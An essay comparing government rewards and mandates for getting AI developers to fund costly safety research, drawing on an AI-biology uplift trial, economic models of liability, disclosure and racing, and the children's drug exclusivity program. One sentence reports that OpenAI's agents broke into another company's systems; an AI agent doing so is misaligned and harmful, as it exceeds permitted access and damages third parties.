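# Rewards versus mandates for getting AI developers to do costly safety research

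## Why might AI developers do too little safety research?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They study the risks of their own systems, and some of that work is profitable because more reliable models sell better. Costly safety research evaluates, studies or reduces an AI system's risks but costs the developer more than it expects to gain. The public may still gain a great deal from it. Governments that want more of it can reward developers for doing it or require them to do it. Drug regulators and environmental agencies have used both methods for decades, while AI legislators have only recently begun.

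### What one study costs

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped biology laboratory. Their tasks together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the internet but no AI, and the other half also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous requests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The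 trial is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one, and it applies only to models that are now well out of date.

Any frontier developer could have run this study. According to METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, it cost $1.9 million, which is roughly what it costs to build a good biology benchmark (a standard set of test questions). *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a trend on which a single large training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The trial's cost is about 0.2 percent of that. No figure for its computing power seems to be public, but 77 people sending an average of 23 prompts a day cannot have needed much. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* identifies a shortage of skilled people, especially in operations, as the main barrier to running more such trials.

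Safety research also takes time. The laboratory work took eight weeks, and the results came out almost six months after the last session, so a developer that had held back a model until it could read them would have waited nearly eight months. GovAI remarks that rigorous long studies do not fit commercial release schedules. No developer appears to have published what a week of such delay costs it.

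Other safety research does use a lot of computing power, and when computing power is scarce, that leaves a company less to sell or to use for building its next model. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its chips among customers, research into stronger models and safety research. He assumes a baseline share of 5 percent for safety. He quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", for which demand has historically exceeded supply.

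A government looking at the Active Site trial might want any of three things from a developer:

- **Running a known test.** Active Site has worked out the method, so someone can now repeat it on each new generation of models. METR notes that most of the cost is fixed and that adding another model is straightforward.
- **Answering an open research question.** In 2025 the trial was itself a piece of open research, because it was unclear whether high benchmark scores carried over to a real laboratory.
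- **Delaying a release** until the test or the research has produced a result.

Running known tests, searching for new discoveries and delaying call for different treatment. An official can check whether a firm ran a known test, but can only require it to try to make a discovery. Delay takes almost no staff or equipment, yet it may be the most expensive of the three for a firm with rivals close behind.

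### Why a developer might not pay

AI developers may do too little safety research because much of the harm from a disaster would fall on others. Most victims of an engineered virus, for example, would never have bought anything from the company whose model helped make it. Suppose a $1.9 million study would remove a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $125 billion, roughly the damage from Hurricane Katrina. The study is worth $12.5 million to society. But if the developer expects to bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost sales, the study is worth $1.25 million to the developer, which will sensibly decline to run it. (The odds and the tenth are invented; the next section covers the formal models.) Trout (2025) makes a similar distinction in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, arguing that competition already pushes firms to fix frequent failures that annoy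 customers, such as chatbots making up facts, but does little about rare catastrophes, because preventing them brings no reliable advantage in the market.

Developers may also do too little safety research because of spillovers, which are benefits that go to others, including competitors, who did not pay for the research. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that one firm's use of a tool for controlling AI systems doesn't limit anyone else's use of it, and that rivals can easily copy such a tool once it is out. The firm that paid for the discovery therefore has little to sell. Trout adds that exploratory work has large upfront fixed costs, which fall on whoever goes first. This problem matters most for open questions, since running a known test on a company's own model mostly yields facts about that model, and competitors learn less from it.

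Courts could in principle make a developer pay for all the harm it causes, which would give it a reason to take harm to outsiders into account. But a firm can't pay more than it has, and harm beyond that amount doesn't deter it. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Trout and Friedman disagree about how much this matters for AI, largely because they have different disasters in mind. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, asks whether developers could survive a $20 billion liability, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. The technology giants plainly could, but in mid-2025 it was doubtful whether startups, including Anthropic, could. Trout still ranked limited ability to pay below the other problems, which surprised him because he had earlier argued the opposite.

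Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised $81 billion, four times Trout's benchmark. That is about half a percent of the estimated $16 trillion that the coronavirus pandemic, Friedman's yardstick, cost the United States. Removing a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that size would be worth $1.6 billion to society, but a fully liable firm with $81 billion to lose would spend at most $8.1 million to remove it. That would pay for the Active Site trial but not for a research program costing hundreds of millions, so being judgment-proof seems to hold back expensive research much more than cheap tests. A later section considers whether insurance or lawsuits could close the gap.

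Competition between developers most strongly discourages delay. Friedman expects the first developer to bring a very capable general model to market to gain large rewards, including market share and easier access to capital. A firm that moves people and chips to safety research may fall behind one that does not, even if both would rather slow down together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Trout notes that a race can in theory produce either too much or too little safety research, depending on what the research returns. His evidence that it has produced too little consists of press reports of firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, or running them after release, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning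 experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority, though the survey records opinions and does not measure a shortfall.

A developer may also prefer not to know whether its model is dangerous. Had the Active Site trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, a company that had commissioned it would have had to add safeguards, hold the model back, or release it with the finding on record for regulators and plaintiffs to discover. A company can avoid those choices by never running the trial. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue that firms have an economic reason to avoid studying or publicizing results that could hurt sales or invite regulation. They classified papers from five AI companies and six American universities and found that only 4 percent of the corporate papers dealt with high-stakes matters in deployed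 products, such as medical use or persuasion. But the figure was 6 percent for the universities, which have no product to protect. Lack of access to company data could explain the low academic figure, as Strauss and colleagues suggest, but the comparison is still weak evidence that companies act on this incentive, even though the incentive itself is easier to establish.

### Reasons to pay anyway

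Developers have their own reasons to invest in safety, including keeping customers, at least where customers can see the failures, and protecting their reputation, which a whole industry can share. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, American plant operators realized that one careless company could ruin them all, so they set up a body to inspect one another. Trout considers it an unusually effective case of self-regulation. It offers limited support for optimism, however, because the operators acted only after an accident, and a federal regulator with the power to revoke licenses backed their efforts. A shared reputation also tempts each firm to leave the careful work to others.

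Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that competition for staff can help drive a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the rest. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but doubts that it goes far enough. He objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic also pulls its rivals toward faster development, and that its own standard is still too low.

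Two decisions by OpenAI allow a rough test of how strong these motives are. In 2023 it pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The pledge was smaller than it sounds because the 20 percent applied to the 2023 stock of chips, and OpenAI's total kept growing. Even so, Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, puts what the team responsible for this research received at 1 to 2 percent, without saying over what period. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, with most of the four years left. Staff and reputation were presumably among the reasons for the pledge, but they were not enough to make OpenAI keep it, and no outsider could check or enforce the allocation.

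Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay pretraining its next model is evidence against the view that AI developers do too little safety research. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and Anthropic put it off by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

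It is hard to say how much the company gave up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modeled the pretraining delay for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and estimated that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks the model slightly understates the effect. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause fell in a natural gap between training runs, which outsiders cannot tell. Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. This is weak evidence, since it covers one morning's trading and the essay contained many other announcements, but it does not support the idea that markets punish every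 delay.

So a leading developer will sometimes slow down without a law or a payment, but governments cannot count on this. OpenAI also paused training after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", beyond case-by-case decisions to slow down. Amodei also calls for compulsory testing in the essay that announced the delay. This suggests that even a believer in the Race to the Top doubts that voluntary action is enough, although a rule that binds every company would also spare Anthropic from slowing down alone.

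### Rewards and mandates

A reward is a benefit the state gives a firm for doing specified work. The firm is free to decline, and if it does, it forgoes only the reward. A mandate is a legal duty to do specified work. A firm that doesn't do the work either breaks the law and faces a penalty or is refused permission to sell its product. A government can apply both to the same research.

| Kind | Tool | How it works |
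|---|---|---|
| Reward | Exclusivity | For a set period, the state keeps competitors from selling a copy of the product |
| Reward | Voucher | The firm earns a right to faster regulatory review, which it can use or sell |
| Reward | Prize | The state pays for a stated result |
| Reward | Tax credit | The firm subtracts part of its research spending from its tax bill |
| Reward | Liability shield | The law blocks or weakens lawsuits against a firm that has met set conditions |
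| Reward | Procurement preference | Suppliers that meet a set standard get an advantage in government purchasing |
| Mandate | Testing duty | The firm must run specified tests on its product |
| Mandate | Research duty | The firm must carry out a study of a stated question |
| Mandate | Outside audit | The firm must let an independent body examine its systems and practices |
| Mandate | Compulsory insurance | The firm must hold cover for specified harms |
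| Mandate | Approval or waiting period | The firm may not release or use a product until a regulator agrees or a set time has passed |

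## When does a reward work better than a requirement, in theory?

Suppose a study costs a firm c and brings it a private benefit b, such as extra sales or fewer lawsuits. With costly safety research c is larger than b, and the difference, c − b, is the cost gap that a government has to overcome. When the government offers a reward R, the firm does the study if

R > c − b.

Under a mandate, the firm compares the gap with the expected penalty, which is the chance p that the regulator catches a violation multiplied by the fine F. It does the study if

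p × F > c − b.

In the previous section's invented example, the trial cost $1.9 million and was worth $1.25 million to the developer, a gap of $650,000. A $700,000 reward would get the trial done, and so would a $7 million fine for skipping it with a one-in-ten chance of detection. If the regulator can instead refuse permission to sell the product, the penalty F is everything the firm would have earned from it, which is why approval rules can be so powerful.

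The two inequalities have the same form, so a reward and an expected penalty of equal size lead the same firms to do the research. They differ in who pays and in what happens if the government sets the wrong amount.

### Five firms

Imagine five firms, each of which could run one study worth 100 to the rest of society. Their cost gaps are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160. Society's net gain from a study is 100 minus the gap, so the first four studies are worth running and the fifth would lose 60.

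A flat reward of 90 gets the first four. They are worth 400 and their gaps add up to 150, for a net gain of 250. But the government pays out 360, 210 more than it needed to. The firm with the smallest gap collects 80 of this excess, which is called the windfall.

A fully enforced mandate produces all five studies and a net gain of 190. The fifth study reduces that gain because the firm must cover a gap of 160 for a study worth 100. If enforcement is weaker and the expected penalty is only 50, three firms comply and the net gain is 230. Weaker enforcement produces a larger net gain here because the wasteful fifth study isn't done, although the worthwhile fourth study is also lost.

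The reward ranks first when the 360 is treated as money that simply moves from taxpayers to firms. But taxes also discourage some work and investment, so collecting a unit of revenue costs society more than one unit. Economists call the extra loss the cost of public funds. At an illustrative 0.3 per unit spent, this loss is 108, which reduces the reward's net gain to 142 and moves it from first place to last.

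| Policy | Studies | Net gain | Public money paid | Net gain after the 0.3 charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 90 | 4 | 250 | 360 | 142 |
| Reward of 41 | 3 | 230 | 123 | 193 |
| Fully enforced mandate | 5 | 190 | 0 | 190 |
| Expected penalty of 50 | 3 | 230 | 0 | 230 |
| Expected penalty of 90 | 4 | 250 | 0 | 250 |

(The table leaves out the cost of inspections and any revenue from fines.)

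The reward of 90 does worse than the weak mandate once public money costs more than about 0.06 per unit, and worse than the full mandate above about 0.17. With a smaller reward of 41, the fourth study doesn't get done, but the payout is so much lower that the reward narrowly beats the full mandate.

In the last row, an expected penalty of 90 gets the same four studies as a reward of 90, without the government paying anyone. If a government could set and collect any penalty, it would have little reason to offer rewards. The case for rewards therefore depends on obstacles to doing that. The fine needed may be more than the firm owns, or the firm may be able to move abroad. Officials may be unable to describe the work well enough to require it. A legislature may also be willing to vote for a benefit but not a penalty.

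Rewards that use no tax money still burden someone. Under exclusivity, for instance, buyers pay higher prices for longer, and some go without the product.

### What the example leaves out

Unlike the official in this example, a real official can't see every gap, and an overestimate does much more damage with a reward than with a penalty. If the official offers a reward of 200, all five firms accept, the government pays out 1,000, and after the 0.3 charge society is 110 worse off than with no policy. An expected penalty of 200 also produces five studies, but the net gain is still 190 because firms that comply pay no fine.

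Firms know their own costs better than officials do, and both rewards and mandates give them reason to exaggerate those costs. A firm seeking a reward will overstate the difficulty of a safety study to get a larger reward, and a firm facing a mandate will do the same in the hope of an exemption or a later deadline.

A reward might also go to firms that would have done the work anyway. If a sixth firm's private benefit already exceeds its cost, it collects 90 for a study it was going to run, and only four of the five rewarded studies are additional. Economists call the additional share, here 80 percent, the reward's additionality. It is hard to measure because nobody observes what a firm would have done without the money. The same difficulty applies to the measured windfalls in children's drug research, which the next section reports.

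The example also assumes that every study is a good one. Suppose a firm could spend 5 on a study that looks adequate but teaches nobody anything. All five firms would do that for a reward of 90 each, and the government would pay 450 for nothing. Under a mandate, they would do it to avoid the fine, and society would waste only 25 but also learn nothing. The example further assumes that five studies are worth five times as much as one. That is fair for a known test on five different models, but for an open research question, the first good answer may be worth nearly as much as all five.

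Over time, a reward makes a business more attractive. If the state pays 90 for testing each new model, a firm with a gap of 10 earns 80 per model and may release more of them, or new firms may enter. A mandate makes the business less attractive and drives some firms out, which is a loss if their products were useful and a gain if the products were dangerous.

### A duty to report findings can discourage testing

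*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a law that requires firms to report what they find about their products' risks but doesn't require them to investigate. The firms don't know how dangerous their products are but can pay to find out.

This example of the model uses invented numbers. A product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The firm earns 32 if buyers know it is safe, 8 if they know it is dangerous, and 18 if they know that nobody has tested it. When the firm must disclose its findings, testing brings either 32 or 8, an average of 20, which is only 2 more than the firm earns without testing. When disclosure is voluntary, the firm announces good results and hides bad ones. Buyers can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding a bad result or never tested, so any silent firm earns something between 8 and 18, say 16. Testing now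 brings 32 or 16, an average of 24, which is 8 more than the firm earns without testing. If the test costs 3, the firm will run it only when it is free to hide the result.

Polinsky and Shavell show that, in their basic model, firms always test more when disclosure is voluntary than when it is compulsory. Testing is worth more to a firm under voluntary disclosure, partly because the firm can withhold a bad result and partly because buyers grow suspicious of firms that have nothing to report. Either rule can still be better for society, because each test is more useful when its result must be disclosed.

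This second conclusion transfers poorly to frontier AI. In the model, the extra tests help because good results let buyers purchase safe products they would otherwise have avoided. With an AI system that might help someone build a virus, the public mostly needs to learn about bad results, and the likely victims aren't customers. However, the model leaves out one benefit of private testing, that a developer may quietly fix a danger it discovers. The effect on the incentive to test seems more robust, and it fits the suspicion that developers may prefer not to know about dangers.

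Liability could remove the problem in principle. If a firm must pay for all harm regardless of how careful it was, buyers expect full compensation and stop caring about test results, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect. This works only if the firm can pay. A negligence rule, under which a careful firm owes nothing, leaves the problem unchanged.

Economists disagree about whether the research that compulsory disclosure discourages is worth having. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that requiring sellers to disclose is good policy, because sellers who are free to keep silent investigate too much. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, replied that the requirement is not ideal when sellers know more than buyers before they begin to investigate. AI developers surely know more than their buyers at that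 point.

A duty to test solves this problem if the regulator knows which test to require. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be clearly desirable if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, but they think regulators know too little for that. A firm can pass every required test and still not know about an important danger. American rules, for example, make bicycle manufacturers test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and make mattress makers expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes but not test whether the smoke is poisonous.

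So this repair suits known tests, such as a repeat of the Active Site trial on a new model, much better than open questions. A reward can also help, provided the government pays for a completed study whatever the result. Paying only for favorable results would bring back the incentive to hide unfavorable ones. In the numerical example, any payment above 1 for a completed study would make the firm test even though it had to publish.

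### Setting the amount of testing

Developers may also honestly disagree with the public about how dangerous their systems are. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm its system will do to others. The developer can try the system on a limited group of users and use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

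If the state charges the developer for harm after it occurs, an optimistic developer will expect a small bill and release too readily. The state could instead set a tax in advance from its own forecast, but the correct tax depends on what the developer privately believes, and the developer would pretend to be pessimistic to lower it. The best policy in the model avoids this problem by having the regulator decide how many people may take part in the trial, then approve or forbid general release based on the results. This works even if the developer couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause.

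This result is narrower than a general case for mandates, because the required beta test is an upper limit on the number of users. Without regulation, the developer would run too large a trial, because it bears little of the harm that the trial does to others. The model includes nothing like an expensive laboratory study that the developer would rather skip. Guerreiro and colleagues say in a footnote that a large enough subsidy for choosing exactly the right trial size would work equally well, and they assume no extra cost to using public money. The mandate outperforms the tax because the regulator chooses a specific amount of testing, which either a penalty or a payment could enforce.

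Martin Weitzman (1974) asked whether a regulator who doesn't know firms' costs should set a price and let firms respond, or dictate a quantity. Dictating the quantity is better when the cost of each additional unit rises slowly but its value to society falls quickly, because a small mistake in the price would then cause a large mistake in the quantity. Setting a price is safer when the cost of each additional unit rises steeply and its value stays constant.

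The five-firm example is of the second kind by construction. The gaps double from one firm to the next and each study is worth the same 100, so a reward or penalty of 90 does better than ordering all five studies. Frontier AI could be of the first kind. If a terrorist can pick whichever model has the weakest safeguards, testing four models out of five achieves little, and most of the value comes from testing the fifth. A reward that any firm may decline is then a poor tool, since the firm that declines may be the one with the weakest safeguards.

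### Which company should the rule bind?

Frontier developers often sell access to their models to other companies, which adapt them for particular uses. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for, say, hospitals. The developer invests in performance and safety first, then the specialist does the same, and they share the revenue.

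In the simplest example from Laufer and colleagues, the finished product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.4, the product's safety falls to 0.4. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 regardless, so it can stop investing in safety and leave all of that work to the specialist, which does only the legal minimum. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this sort backfires in every version of the model with quadratic costs (costs that grow with the square of investment) in which both companies would have invested in both performance and safety without regulation.

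A rule that binds only the developer never backfires in the model. Well-chosen minimums for both companies can raise both companies' profits, because each can then invest in safety without worrying that the other will take advantage. In the same simple example, the two companies' combined payoff is highest with minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product, which doubles the unregulated level of safety. Where this worry is what holds firms back, a government doesn't need to pay them for safety.

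Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, doubts Laufer and colleagues' finding that minimum standards can backfire. In his model, one developer bargains over the price of access with several competing customers, such as travel agencies with chatbots, and minimum standards never reduce total safety investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler cost function and to their not modeling competition and bargaining directly. In both models, a minimum standard for the original developer does not lower safety, so the disagreement matters less for frontier safety research than it might seem.

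Tsoy also compares audits and fines with subsidies. Audits and fines raise safety investment but cut profits, and a strict enough standard could drive the developer out of the market. Subsidies raise both investment and profits but need public money. The five-firm example has the same trade-off, but Tsoy doesn't put a figure on the cost of the money. He also sees a reason to subsidize the developer in particular: it can't charge its customers for the full benefit of a safer model, so it may invest too little. Taxes on the companies that benefit could cover part of the subsidy. However, Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, and he considers everyday errors, such as bad legal advice from a chatbot, and expressly excludes catastrophic risks.

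### When developers are racing

A reward can make matters worse if the firm can spend it on speed. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win a race, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. The subsidy in the model makes computing power cheaper for either use.

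If the developers are alike, cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely only when a 1 percent increase in the computing power spent on safety raises safety by more than a 1 percent increase in the computing power spent on performance lowers it. The gain is α percent and the loss is θβ percent, where β measures how quickly performance grows with computing power and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. Nobody knows whether α is greater than θβ.

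A small subsidy to a single developer can raise the risk of disaster, while a very large one can bring the risk close to zero, because rivals stop competing and the favored developer is then free to be careful. Jensen and colleagues point out that the large subsidy would fail if the developer valued performance for its own sake as well as for winning. It would also require the state to pick the winner. They found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of values, so the patterns have not been proven to hold in general.

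In practice, a reward should pay for completed safety work, not general resources. Jensen and colleagues also describe an earlier model, by Han and colleagues (2021), that is more favorable to rewards. In it, taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both lower risk, but only the taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation.

Racing weakens mandates too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several companies racing through the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. (The prize in the title is commercial leadership and has nothing to do with a state reward.) A company accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the accumulated danger of catastrophe by at least

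Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of companies and r is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits. κ measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner. The first term is Nr rather than r because each company counts only its own share of the danger it adds. With three companies and Gan's figures, the first term is 0.75 percent a month and the second is 7.5 percent, for a total of about 8.3 percent. If one rule slowed every company equally, none would fall behind the others and the threshold would be r alone, or 0.25 percent a month.

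A mandate that raises every company's safety work from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, but the companies respond by racing faster, and research into stronger models goes from 50 to 75 percent of computing power. With the same safety work and a common limit on speed, the chance is 4 percent. If only one company slows to the pace that would be best for the whole industry, its rivals slow part of the way, and the industry gets 27 percent of the benefit of a common rule.

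Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It calls for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so he expects it to lower risk somewhat without slowing the race.

The percentages shouldn't be taken literally. The 75 percent is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that the companies would race at the speed he had assumed. When he starts from 25 percent instead, a common rule still lowers the risk a great deal, to 3.8 percent. The model also leaves out income from customers during the race, and companies in it can't choose how much safety work to do.

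Still, the comparison suggests why paying a company to delay would be expensive. The payment has to make up for the company's lost chance of leading the industry. A rule that makes every company wait removes most of that loss, which shrinks the cost gap in the inequalities at the start of this section. But a national rule can't make foreign rivals wait, and Jensen and colleagues warn that countries may regulate too little in order to outcompete one another.

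### Predictions

In theory, a mandate works better than a reward when a regulator can specify and check the work, when the work is worth more than its extra cost at nearly every firm, and when the firm most likely to decline a reward is also the most dangerous. Known tests of frontier models fit these conditions well. A required delay also fits if the rule covers the main competitors. The mandate should apply to the original developer, and any developer required to report test results should also be required to run the tests.

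A reward works better than a requirement when officials want an answer but can't say in advance how to find it, or when the fine needed to make a firm comply is more than it could pay. A reward also makes sense when gaps differ so much that some studies aren't worth their cost, although a moderate penalty would sort firms in the same way. The reward should depend on finished work of adequate quality, and it should be smaller when public money is more costly to raise.

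Experience with drug and environmental law can test these ideas. If they are right, a reward that grows with a product's sales, as exclusivity does, would attract studies of best-selling products first, whether or not the public most needs those studies, and would pay the largest windfalls for them. A mandate would produce studies only where firms expect a penalty for missing them, so the weak enforcement of children's drug studies is a useful case. Firms that must report dangers would look for fewer of them unless the law also specifies where they must look.

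## What did extra market exclusivity buy in children's drug research?

Doctors have long given children drugs tested only in adults. The Congressional Research Service (2007) estimated that about 75 percent of drugs had never been studied in children. Doctors can't reliably scale down an adult dose for a child, because the way the body absorbs a drug changes as its organs mature.

Drug companies had little reason to test their drugs in children. American doctors may prescribe a drug to children even if it was tested and approved only for adults, so companies could make those sales without paying for a pediatric trial. Good trial results would add few sales, and bad results could reduce them. A company could therefore expect to recover almost none of the study's cost through sales.

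In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) urged companies to submit more data on children but did not require new studies. *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007) describes the number of new studies as minimal. In 1997 Congress added a reward of six more months without generic competition for companies that completed the children's studies the FDA asked for. Congress renewed the offer in 2002 through the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act. The program is still running, and the FDA's *List of Determinations Including Written Request* has an entry from April 2026.

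### How the reward works

GAO's *Pediatric Drug Research* (2007), a report by the office that audits federal programs for Congress, describes the procedure:

1. The FDA sends the company a written request, which sets out the studies it wants and a deadline. The idea usually comes from the company. Companies had proposed about 80 percent of the requests issued by October 2011, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Outcomes of Written Requests, Requirements, Studies, and Labeling Changes* (2012), although the FDA sometimes changed the proposals a great deal.
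2. The company accepts or declines. If it declines, it loses only the reward.
3. The company runs the studies and sends in its reports. The FDA generally has 90 days to decide whether they meet the terms of the request.
4. If they do, the FDA keeps generic copies off the market for six months beyond the end of the drug's existing protection. It does this whatever the studies found.

The extension covers sales to adults as well as children, so six months can be worth a lot. It also makes buyers wait longer for cheap generics. Love, Ress and Cassedy (2023), in *Mismatch between the Cost to Perform Pediatric Extension Trials and the Cost to the Public*, give the example of the psychiatric drug Latuda, which cost public insurance programs $44.85 a pill in 2021. By 2023, a generic version sold for 26 cents.

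### What the studies found

*Drug Development for Pediatric Populations* (Zisowsky, Krause and Dingemanse, 2010) reports that by August 2010 the FDA had issued 394 written requests for pediatric studies and granted exclusivity 173 times. Some of the other requested studies were still running. The FDA's latest count of drugs granted exclusivity, in *Pediatric Exclusivity Granted*, is 327.

Most of the early research probably wouldn't have happened without the offer of exclusivity, since companies had done so little when the FDA merely asked. Declined requests are further evidence of this. Companies turned down 41 of 214 requests between 2002 and 2005 for drugs that still had market protection, and GAO found that nobody was studying any of those 41. However, the FDA has sometimes requested studies that a company had already started or finished. The share of research that depends on the reward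 has probably also fallen since 2003, when Congress made some children's studies compulsory, because a company can now earn exclusivity for work it has to do anyway. The FDA said in 2023 that it would be more selective about granting exclusivity for such work (Schmitt 2023, *Dual draft guidances outline FDA vision for pediatric drug development, exclusivity*).

The results often contradicted what doctors had been doing. Li and colleagues found important label changes for 20 of the 59 drugs whose studies reached the FDA from 2002 to 2004. Twelve drugs had not worked in children, nine had new safety information and five needed different doses (some drugs are in more than one group). But 108 of the 189 drugs that had earned exclusivity through 2012 gained a new or wider approved use in children, according to *Impact of pediatric exclusivity on drug labeling and demonstrations of efficacy* (Wharton,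 Murphy and colleagues, 2014).

The most alarming finding was that certain antidepressants increase suicidal thinking and behavior in young patients. FDA advisers voted for a prominent warning about this risk, and most of the evidence came from trials that companies had run to earn exclusivity. A company would very likely not have paid for that discovery without the reward. The program produced it because the FDA rewards completed studies whatever their results, an approach supported by the disclosure model in the previous section.

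The FDA, though, traditionally left results off a drug's label if they did not support using the drug in children, so doctors could miss them. In 2012 the label of the antifungal drug fluconazole still did not mention that it had worked no better than an older drug against ringworm of the scalp. The Institute of Medicine lists 14 active ingredients that earned exclusivity without any addition to the label, and for five of them the FDA had posted nothing about the results. In 2007 Congress required labels to include what the studies found, good or bad.

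### What companies earned

Li and colleagues chose nine drugs, each from a different area of medicine. They estimated what the trials had cost from the companies' final reports and from industry databases of contract prices. To estimate the reward, they took six months of sales and subtracted 10 percent for discounts, half of the rest for production and marketing, and 30 percent of the remainder for tax. Before an adjustment for timing, the reward is

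R = ½ × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 × S ≈ 0.16 × S,

where S is the drug's annual sales. The cost of the study does not appear in this formula, and neither does its value to children.

The median net gain was $134 million, but results varied widely. A drug for acid reflux with sales of about $3.8 billion a year gained $507.9 million from trials that cost $6.9 million after tax. An antibiotic with sales of about $28 million lost $8.9 million because its trials cost $13.2 million.

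These returns are probably too high to be typical. Five of the nine drugs sold more than $1 billion a year, compared with 22 percent of the 59 drugs from the same period. Li and colleagues also left out the cost of animal studies and of developing children's versions such as liquids. And they attributed all of a drug's sales during the six months to exclusivity, which assumes that generics would otherwise have taken all of those sales immediately.

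*Labeling Changes and Costs for Clinical Trials* (Sinha, Najafzadeh and colleagues, 2018) covered much more of the program, with 54 drugs that earned exclusivity between 2007 and 2012. It estimated costs from per-patient industry figures and added 10 percent a year for the cost of capital. The median cost was $36.4 million. Among the 48 drugs with enough financial information, the median net return was $176 million, and the median ratio of net return to cost was 680 percent, or $6.80 on top of each dollar invested. For a quarter of the drugs, the ratio was 80 percent or less.

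Brennan (2018), in *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?*, describes the $36.4 million as the cost of one trial, but it must be the cost per drug. Brennan puts the total for all 141 trials at $4.9 billion, and the costs in the top quarter start at $100.6 million. If these were costs per trial, the 35 most expensive trials would have cost at least $3.5 billion, and the next two quarters would bring that minimum to about $5.4 billion, which is more than Brennan's total.

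*Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* (Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues, 2024) examined four drugs whose makers had paid a publicly supported research network to run most of the trials. The trials cost $156 million in total, and exclusivity brought in $1,237 million. That revenue is before production costs and tax, so it isn't comparable with the profits in the other two studies. But the paper assumes, more realistically, that generics would have taken 55 percent of sales in the first six months.

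Two of their drugs show how loosely the reward follows the research:

| | Ruxolitinib | Eribulin |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 2 | 3 |
| Patients in the FDA's request | Up to 276 | About 70 |
| Revenue from exclusivity | $741 million | $42 million |
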